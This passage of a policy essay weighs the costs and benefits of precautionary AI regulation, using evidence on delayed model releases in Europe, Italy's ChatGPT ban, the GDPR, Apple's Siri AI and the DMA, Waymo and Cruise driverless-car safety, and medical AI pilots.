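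GovAI judged the causes from public sources, so its results depend partly on what companies chose to reveal. A company that has run short of computing power may prefer to blame a regulator. Another may keep quiet about a legal worry to avoid attracting attention.

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, yet it had about a third fewer delays than the EU. GovAI attributes the gap to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, much of the delay came from how authorities applied the law and could be reduced without changing its text. Language may also have contributed to the gap, since an English-only product suits Britain better than most of the EU.

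The percentages don't measure how much Europeans lost, because a minor update counts as much as a major new model, and a week's delay as much as a refusal to release. Many well-known delays also ended fairly soon. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features as products that European law had held up. All of them have since arrived in some form, Sora in less than three months.

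### Why the study barely tested the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026). One of them, John Lidiard, wants policymakers to consider delays when designing AI rules, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

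Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force by then, so they evidently didn't stop those launches. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their legal departments and had more to gain from selling widely. Regulators had also clarified how privacy law applied to chatbots.

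In those months, access depended more on the developers and the US government. Companies offered a few models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Anthropic later withdrew Mythos and the widely available Fable because of US export controls. GovAI thinks that American national security policy may now hinder European access more than European regulation does.

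### What the privacy delays changed

A delay protects people's privacy only if the company uses it to change something. In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to postpone training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta put off the European launch of its AI assistant until March 2025, when it released a text-only version. It began the training that May, after improving its notices and making its objection form easier to use, which gave Europeans a better chance to keep their posts out of the training data.

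Meta's Llama 3.2 models are a clearer example of a delay without a safety gain. In September 2024, Meta released versions that could interpret images, and anyone could download the files. Their licence gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, and Meta cited Europe's unpredictable regulation as the reason. A hospital in Lyon that respected the licence couldn't build on these versions, but a fraudster there could ignore it and find a copy. Withholding them also removed nobody's personal data, because Meta had already finished training them.

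### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI had already fixed the fault, but the Garante had wider objections. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and in April the Garante listed what the company had to do to restore the service. ChatGPT became available again on 28 April, about four weeks after it was blocked.

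| The Garante's objection | OpenAI's response | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data | It published a fuller explanation | None directly, though people could make better-informed choices |
| OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data | It relied on legitimate interest and gave Europeans a form for objecting | Less personal data in later training, if people used the form |
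| ChatGPT produced false statements about real people | OpenAI let people request the deletion of errors that it couldn't correct | Reduced for people who noticed an error and complained |
| Nothing kept young children out | New users gave a date of birth, and teenagers had to confirm that a parent agreed | Probably small, since a child can lie |

These measures gave people more control over their data but didn't change the model. OpenAI didn't retrain it without Italians' personal information, and ChatGPT could still invent facts. Some of the gains reached other countries, since the objection form was available across the EU. In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

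In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared hourly output in Italy with output in other European countries before and after the ban, which largely cancels out any shock that hit all these countries, such as a shared public holiday. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

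Workarounds probably explain part of the recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it. They found that Italians searched Google much more for ways around internet blocks and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Someone who reached ChatGPT this way got the same model with the same faults. The ban therefore reduced exposure by less than a fully effective block would have, and it inconvenienced people who obeyed it more than people who got around it.

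The size of the productivity loss is less certain than the first paper implies. In a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the quality as well as the quantity of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. During the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The study therefore doesn't support a simple claim that the ban made programmers less productive, and it didn't cover students, translators or other users. It also covers ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, when few programmers relied on AI for much of their work.

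The ban delayed a useful product for only a month and secured modest privacy protections that lasted much longer. Whether the ban was worthwhile depends on how much people value those protections and whether the Garante could have obtained them by setting a deadline while the service continued. By late April, the Garante was already doing this for age checks, letting the service run while OpenAI had months to plan and introduce a proper system.

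### The apps that disappeared after the GDPR

A count of late releases leaves out products that nobody launched anywhere. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel looked for such losses in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following months.

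Many apps have hardly any users, so the exits sound worse than they were. The missing launches may matter more, because developers can't easily tell which apps will succeed. Suppose one new app in a hundred becomes popular and nobody can predict which. If 10,000 apps launch instead of 20,000, users lose 100 popular apps. If developers could predict success perfectly, they would abandon only the failures, and users would lose almost nothing. Janssen and colleagues estimated demand for apps and concluded that the GDPR would reduce both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

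That estimate relies on a model of the market. The researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any app that serves Europeans and so affected developers worldwide. Google was also removing apps that broke its own rules during those years, which could account for some of the exits.

The estimate leaves out the value of privacy, and there is evidence that the law reduced tracking. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz studied a company that collects data from travel websites. After the GDPR let people refuse tracking, the company could observe about 12.5% fewer consumers, although it could follow the rest for longer. The GDPR therefore reduced some people's exposure to tracking while removing many apps. This trade-off between two things people value contradicts the claim that precaution does not lower risk.

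The study also covers a market of small developers, some of whom work alone. A large AI company can pay lawyers to find a way to comply, which may be why GovAI found so few models withheld. Small companies that build products on those models would be a closer parallel to the developers in the study, but no comparable count exists for them.

### Siri AI

In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that can work across a user's apps. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that it would not offer the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. The assistant would also be unavailable on Apple Watches there, because they need a paired iPhone with Siri AI. People in the EU could still use it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

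Apple blames the DMA. It says regulators would require it to give any company's assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. An attacker might then hijack an assistant and steal passwords or photos. Apple says it designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let other assistants use the same features safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

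The Commission blames Apple. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to Newsday. In a longer statement, quoted by Markeviciute in *The EU’s Digital Markets Act*, the Commission says that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for an exemption instead. With that exemption, no other assistant would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. Markeviciute is sceptical of the law and notes that technology companies complain of "moving goalposts", because the Commission keeps reassessing what counts as compliance.

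Apple and the Commission may be describing the same offer. Under Apple's plan, Siri AI could have had, for up to 18 months, features that competitors lacked. Apple could describe that as a safe transition and the Commission could describe it as an exemption.

The German technology site mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that the law is a pretext. It says Apple probably hadn't finished the product and that the test version lacks many languages, including German. Missing languages might explain a delay in Germany, but not in Ireland, where most people speak English. Apple also withheld Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad while offering it on the Mac. The DMA fits this pattern better than an unfinished product does, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's.

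Apple's decision to offer Siri AI on Macs, where it restricts software less than on iPhones, also weakens its argument about security. But phones hold more of most people's private information, and having more assistants with deep access gives attackers more targets. The added danger would depend on safeguards that Apple and the Commission have been negotiating.

Those talks seem to have improved. Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June. The launch was still blocked when *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the call. According to MacRumors (2026), an EU official contrasted Apple with Google, whose changes to Android had led to a formal consultation on how it could comply. By early November, mobiFlip described the mood as cautiously optimistic, but Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones.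 The site guessed that it would arrive in spring 2027.

Europeans have therefore lost a convenience for some months. They can still open ChatGPT or another AI app on an iPhone, though it can't control other apps in the same way. In return, they may eventually get a choice of assistants with the same powers as Siri. The DMA was not meant to make assistants safer, and if Apple is right, complying with it too soon would make them more dangerous. The case shows that a European law can delay an AI product, but not that a safety rule failed to reduce a danger.

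### Since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the months since then are the first real test of that part of the AI Act. Siri AI is the most prominent AI product missing from the EU in this period, and Apple attributes its absence to the DMA. No large developer seems to have publicly given the AI Act as its reason for withholding a model since August. But four months is a short time, and companies may behave differently after the first fine.

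Smaller developers have shown little visible reaction to the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets, for mentions of the Act up to early September 2026. Among more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, they found only about 1,500 that mentioned it. Most of the mentions on description pages were statements about compliance or who was responsible for it, and some developers said the Act didn't apply to them.

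This is weak evidence that the Act has not driven developers away, because many may not know about it and the search can't find models that were never uploaded. The Act also imposes fewer requirements on free open-source models, whose developers usually need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The same evidence gives little reason to think that the Act has made these models safer, since adding a line that tells users to follow the law doesn't change the model or who can download it.

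### What companies say they have lost

Technology companies give much higher estimates of the harm. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States. Six in ten European firms reported delayed access to the most advanced models. The association calculates that delays cost the average European firm between $109,000 and $375,000 a year.

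The group campaigns against these laws, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. This is a reason to check the group's figures but not to dismiss them. The six-in-ten result can be consistent with GovAI's 11%, because a firm could answer yes if it had waited for just one model.

In Europe, 58% of AI developers said that regulation had delayed their own launches, compared with 44% in the United States. The difference of 14 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 58%, though the American developers described most of their delays as moderate.

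The money estimate contains a mistake that inflates it. Most of the supposed loss consists of savings that firms missed while they waited for AI models. To calculate it for a year's delay, the association starts with a typical firm's operating costs of $1.75 million and multiplies them by four shares:

- 85% of firms saved money with AI.
- 60% faced delays.
- 50% of the savings depended on the delayed models, by assumption.
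- 70% of the loss remained after workarounds, also by assumption.

The result is about $313,000, but the calculation leaves out how much AI saves. The 85% is the share of firms that saved anything, and their median saving in the survey was only 8.9% of costs. Omitting that figure amounts to assuming that AI eliminates all of a firm's operating costs. Including it reduces the loss from a year's delay to about $28,000, and from a three-month delay to about $7,000.

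The rest of the estimate is $31,000 to $62,000 per firm in lost revenue, based on the assumption that firms that lost clients also lost 5–10% of their sales. Under that assumption, the corrected total is roughly $38,000 to $90,000 a year instead of $109,000 to $375,000. For a firm with typical revenue of $2.15 million, that is about 2–4% of sales, which is still a substantial cost if the survey answers are accurate and regulation caused the delays.

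## The cost of delay in driverless cars and medical AI

When an AI model arrives late in Europe, firms mostly lose money and users lose some convenience. In driving and medicine, delay can also lead to deaths, because what people use instead is dangerous too. The usual alternative to a driverless taxi is a human driver, and more than 35,000 people a year die on American roads. Patients without a medical AI may see a doctor instead, but those who can't get an appointment go without care.

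### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has published more driverless crash data than any rival. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the company's figures, with some rounding.

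| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the benchmark figure for injury crashes because drivers don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that increase, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

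Waymo's staff made this comparison using a method they had published in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Outsiders can check the crashes because American regulators require companies to report them, but they have to rely on Waymo's own figures for the mileage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made a separate comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. Insurance claims also point to large reductions,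 according to the review of earlier work in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

The two analyses agree less closely in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is adjusted for unreported crashes and for the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas theirs covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both found fewer injury crashes for Waymo in the city, by 90% and 76% respectively, but the size of the advantage is open to considerable dispute because the benchmarks differ fivefold.

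Some of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. That can't explain the drop in airbag deployments, since airbags go off in empty cars too. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Because those drivers are on the road, it is the right benchmark for deciding whether to allow the cars, but it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person.

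The results don't cover snow or freeways, and they don't apply to other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

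### Too few deaths to compare

No one died in the 64 crashes, but this is weak evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as they are would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars could have had no more than one for the difference to pass the usual statistical test. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result, and it reports deaths and serious injuries only as a combined figure.

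A raw count of deaths involving Waymos would be misleading anyway. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The count would include his death, though it is weak evidence of how the Waymo drove.

### RAND's simulation

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared three policies: allowing driverless cars when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They simulated hundreds of possible futures, varying factors such as how fast the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them.

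The 10% policy saved the most lives in nearly every future in the short run and in all of them in the long run. In some futures it saved over half a million more lives than a stricter policy.

This result follows almost directly from the assumptions that the cars are safer than human drivers at release and keep improving afterward. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year on the roads in question. Cars that are 10% safer save 100 lives a year, and ten years later a 90% safer version saves 900 a year. A country that waits for the better version saves nobody in those ten years, so its total number of lives saved stays 1,000 lower.

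Waiting can save more lives if early release slows progress. Suppose a crash by an early car caused a public backlash that delayed the better version. Each year of delay would mean 800 more deaths, so a delay of more than 15 months would cause more deaths than early release had prevented. Such a backlash is plausible. Teoh and colleagues point out that two notorious crashes, by an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise taxi in 2023, reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes.

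The 10% policy also depends on regulators being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. A fleet would need to drive roughly 30 billion miles, more than 100 times Waymo's total, to show a difference that small in deaths alone. Regulators would have to rely on injuries, simulations and judgement, and might approve a car that was slightly less safe than a human driver.

The choice between allowing slightly safer cars now and waiting for much safer ones is less relevant to Waymo, whose cars already have over 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though RAND's thresholds concerned deaths. The choice still matters for newer companies with less experience.

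### What a two-year delay would cost

Suppose driverless cars could replace 10 billion miles of human driving a year, about 0.3% of all American driving. In 2023 Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles. The rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Human drivers would therefore have about 126 deaths a year over those 10 billion miles. If AI halves the rate, a two-year delay costs

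100 × 1.26 × 0.5 × 2 = 126 lives.

The answer changes in proportion to the safety gain, and becomes negative if the cars are worse than people.

| Change in the death rate with AI | Effect of a two-year delay |
|---|---|
| 90% lower | 227 more deaths |
| 50% lower | 126 more deaths |
| 10% lower | 25 more deaths |
| No change | None |
| 10% higher | 25 fewer deaths |
| 50% higher | 126 fewer deaths |

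Ten billion miles is about 37 times what Waymo has driven so far, so no company could reach that figure quickly, and a delay would do less harm in its early years. The calculation also assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human-driven one. If people took robotaxis instead of trains, or made extra trips, the gain would shrink. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, driverless cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

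A regulator doesn't know in advance which row of the table is true. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the cars halve deaths and a 30% chance that they raise them by half. Releasing them at once would save about 50 lives on average over the two years. If a pilot could immediately show whether the cars reduce deaths, the regulator would release them only if they do, and would save 88 lives on average. A real pilot takes time, and would have to finish within about ten months to save more lives than immediate release over those two years. Over a longer period the pilot's result would save more lives, since dangerous cars would otherwise stay on the road for longer.

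### Permits in California and New York

In California, Waymo needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where its cars may drive without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. The DMV approved a larger area on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's request to the commission. The commission approved that request on 14 August 2026 (CPUC 2026), nearly nine months later, though Waymo may have taken some of that time to apply. CBS News reported that Waymo had wanted to carry its first San Diego passengers in mid-2026, pending the commission's approval.

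If the wait prevented 10 million driverless miles that would have replaced human-driven ones, it would have led to about 12 extra injury crashes based on the institute's crash rates, or about 31 based on Waymo's. A second review might justify those extra crashes if it found hazards the first had missed, but the approval alone doesn't show whether it found any.

New York is stricter. State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City. The requirement keeps out driverless taxi companies regardless of their records, so Waymo can't get in by presenting evidence from Phoenix or San Francisco.

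California's latest restriction is much narrower. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. The DMV then banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars can still use ordinary streets.

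Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones. But Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already paused freeway rides in May and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen similar incursions. After the November order, Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in other states too.

The good safety record covers only ordinary streets, so it can't show that this ban was a mistake. The ban could create other risks, since some passengers will ride with human drivers instead, and others will take a Waymo along slower streets with more junctions and pedestrians. Still, the DMV acted on repeated failures, restricted only the roads where they happened and told the company how to get the restriction lifted.

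### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her as well. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath it. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety*.

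Cruise staff met the California DMV the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV said that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement, which may have worsened the woman's injuries. Cruise later published the findings of a law firm it had hired. The firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event but had not pointed out the dragging. It found no proof that they meant to deceive anyone. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) quotes the firm's verdict of "a failure of leadership".

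On 24 October the California DMV suspended, for "no set time", Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise soon grounded its driverless cars everywhere (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

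The suspension came after the harm had happened, so it wasn't strictly precautionary. But the DMV could act within weeks because Cruise needed a permit to operate. The order removed a real hazard, a car that could drive off with a person trapped underneath. It applied only to Cruise, so Waymo kept driving in San Francisco, and most of the miles in the safety comparisons were driven later. A citywide ban would have prevented the same harm from Cruise, but it would also have prevented those miles from being driven.

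The case also shows that rules that respond to failures work only if regulators hear about the failures. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, and the suspension was partly a penalty for the company's failure to disclose it. If the DMV hadn't found out, the same software might have stayed on the road.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a gradual approach in medicine. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began there that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

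- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, a powerful acne pill that causes severe birth defects. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. With a renewal, a doctor has already decided to prescribe the drug, and running out of it may be more dangerous than renewing it.

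Acne is rarely life-threatening, so the pilot carries little risk and can save few lives directly. It may still be useful for testing whether doctors and an AI agree on prescriptions. It has been running for only two months, which is too short to know how patients fared.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois, by contrast, passed a law that took effect in August 2025 and bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

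Chatbots can give harmful advice. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. But the Illinois law gives companies no way to earn permission in stages by showing good results. It also does little about general chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy, so people who can't afford a therapist can still confide in them at any hour. If the law mainly removes products that psychologists built and tested, it could push people towards less suitable ones.

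The best trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot gives some reason to think that delaying such products keeps help from people who need it. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the Therabot users with depression, significantly more than in the waiting-list group. A waiting list is a fair comparison for people who would otherwise get no treatment. But the trial was small and short, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which a company with a million users might not do.

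Under the EU's medical device regulation, companies that make software to inform diagnosis or treatment must provide evidence and usually get a certificate from an independent body before they can sell it. The requirements are stricter if a mistake could cause death or irreversible harm. Under the previous rules, many makers of such software could certify it themselves. Independent certification often takes more than a year, and the AI Act will add duties from August 2028. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that EU rules on AI, including those for healthcare, are less about individual rights than about managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They say the United States gives more weight to flexibility and innovation.

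### Whether medical AI helps patients

Some of the strongest evidence for medical AI comes from the EU. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues compared breast screening by two radiologists with screening in which AI picked out the scans that needed a second look. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% fewer scans to read. Fewer women in the AI group had a cancer found between screenings, but the difference was small enough that the researchers claimed only that AI was no worse, and they did not show that it reduced deaths.

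An imperfect tool can do a lot of good when the alternative is no care. Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied 164 young Americans with diabetes, which can damage the eyes. Every patient offered an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Even if the AI had missed one in ten cases of eye damage, it would have found far more cases than the specialists, because most of the patients referred to them did not go.

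Hospitals have also adopted tools that worked badly. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a program from the software company Epic that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At their Michigan hospital, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alarms for 18% of all patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the program, and no regulator had made Epic prove that it worked. An independent test in a few hospitals would have revealed the problem before the program spread.

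### What staged approval can miss

Staged approval suits faults like that one, which are common and easy to notice. If Utah's AI chose the wrong cream for one patient in 20, doctors should see about five mistakes among the first 100 prescriptions and correct them before anyone used the cream. Patients who got good prescriptions would lose almost nothing from the review.

It works much less well for rare harms. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one case.

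| How often the harm occurs | In 100 patients | In 500 patients | In 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 63% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if doctors recognise the harm when it happens. A reviewer can spot a bad prescription on a screen but can't see a reaction that starts three weeks later. Yet a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would injure 1,000 people if a million used the product. Companies therefore need to keep following patients after the last stage, and regulators need the power to restrict a product again.

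Checking a sample of an AI's decisions can miss harms to people outside that sample. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before it was introduced. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, checking the AI's decisions would not reveal it.

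A product can also change after it passes review. Waymo updates the software in its fleet, and a faulty update could give hundreds of cars the same fault at once. Its freeway problems returned after an earlier recall over the same issue, so passing one review wasn't enough. California's 2026 rules provide a useful safeguard by letting local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area during an incident, according to Sierra Daily News.

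Stages can cause delay. Under the 1962 drug law, for example, requirements grew and useful medicines arrived late. Each stage should have a deadline and a clear standard for passing, so that a regulator can't hold up a safe product just by failing to decide.

Harms that cannot be undone are the hardest case. Stopping a trial at the 500th patient protects later patients but does not help a baby already born with a defect. A small first stage limits the number of such cases, which may be acceptable when the drug treats a fatal disease and the patients understand the risk, but not when it treats acne. Utah was right to limit the AI to treatments for the skin before any patient signed up.

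## Which AI hazards a single jurisdiction can reduce

A jurisdiction's power over an AI hazard depends on whether the people who could cause the harm need something it controls. Utah can limit what an AI prescribes there because the patients and pharmacies are in Utah and the company needs the state's permission to operate. But no state rule on how people may use AI will stop someone abroad from using a model on a rented computer to attack a Utah hospital.

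Lawmakers can restrict how people use AI, which AI products companies sell, how developers train models, and whether developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can run and change it without the developer's help. The table gives estimates of how much a rule in one large market would reduce harm inside that market.

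| Hazard | Rule on use | Rule on sale | Rule on training | Rule on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair hiring software | A lot, if someone checks employers | A lot | A little | A little |
| Harmful therapy chatbots | A little, since people use them in private | A lot for therapy products, less for general chatbots | Some | A little |
| Fake intimate images | Some, though culprits are hard to find | A lot for casual users | Some | Some, but only for future models |
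| Cyberattacks and help with weapons | A little | Some, through safeguards on models that companies host | Some, until rivals catch up | Some, until rivals catch up |
| Loss of human control | A little | A little, if the danger arises before sale | Some, by making local developers safer | Some |

The entries for training apply mainly to the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. A European rule on training would cover few of these developers.

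### Hiring and therapy

An employer in Paris has to obey French and EU law even if its hiring software comes from California. Any harm also occurs there, because the applicants want jobs in Paris. The difficulty is writing a rule that employers can't easily evade.

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly bias audit and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and it lets employers decide whether theirs do. Some of the other 373 may not have used a covered tool, so it's unclear how many broke the law, but with so few audits published, the law revealed very little about hiring software.

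Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect similar behaviour under the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that work with some autonomy. A company could have a person approve the software's choices and then argue that the Act doesn't apply. This approval would do little for job applicants, since people tend to defer to a computer's advice. The researchers cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000, which gives companies a reason to try to avoid the Act. Most of the Act had not taken effect, so the researchers had few real examples and their list covers possible tactics rather than observed ones.

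As one precedent, Yew and colleagues say that seed producers responded to the EU's GM rules by using radiation and chemicals, which those rules exempt, to make crops with similar qualities. Not all of this was done to avoid the rules, but AI developers could switch techniques in the same way to escape a rule on AI.

Therapy chatbots are harder to control than hiring software, because a ban on AI therapy like the one in Illinois does not cover general chatbots. A rule for general chatbots would cover more of the conversations in which people seek help. Since January 2026, for example, California has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

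### The EU's ban on fake intimate images

The EU's ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the ban as covering realistic images, audio and video of identifiable people.

The ban is three days old, and there is no evidence yet of its effect. That effect will depend on who makes these images. A teenager who sees an advert for an "undressing" app may give up if the app is no longer available. Someone more determined can download an open-weight image model and run it at home, where no inspector will see it. If casual users make most of the images, the ban could still prevent a lot of harm, but nobody knows what share they make.

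Earlier cases suggest that pressure on companies has some effect. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 about ten had closed or become unavailable in California. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of women and children, X said it would block its Grok chatbot from making images of real people in underwear in countries where such images were illegal. Reporters soon found ways around some of the restrictions. In both cases companies changed what they offered in particular places, but the evidence doesn't show how many fewer images people made.

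This hazard also crosses borders. Someone in Ohio can make a fake image of a woman in Lyon and post it where her colleagues will see it. The EU can make a platform remove the image in Europe, but it has little power over the person who made it.

Even so, the ban is easy to justify. The harm is certain, and an app that makes fake nude images of strangers has almost no legitimate use, so even a modest reduction in harm outweighs what people lose. The main loss would be medical and artistic images that companies block to be safe. A fair test of the ban would compare the number of victims in the EU and in similar countries without a ban. Complaints alone would be a poor measure, because more victims may complain once they know the apps are illegal.

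### Accidents and attacks

A criminal who wants to attack a hospital will look for whichever model will help, so strict safeguards at nine developers achieve little if a tenth has an equally good model with no safeguards. A developer's safeguards against accidents, however, can reduce the risk from its own models even if other developers have none.

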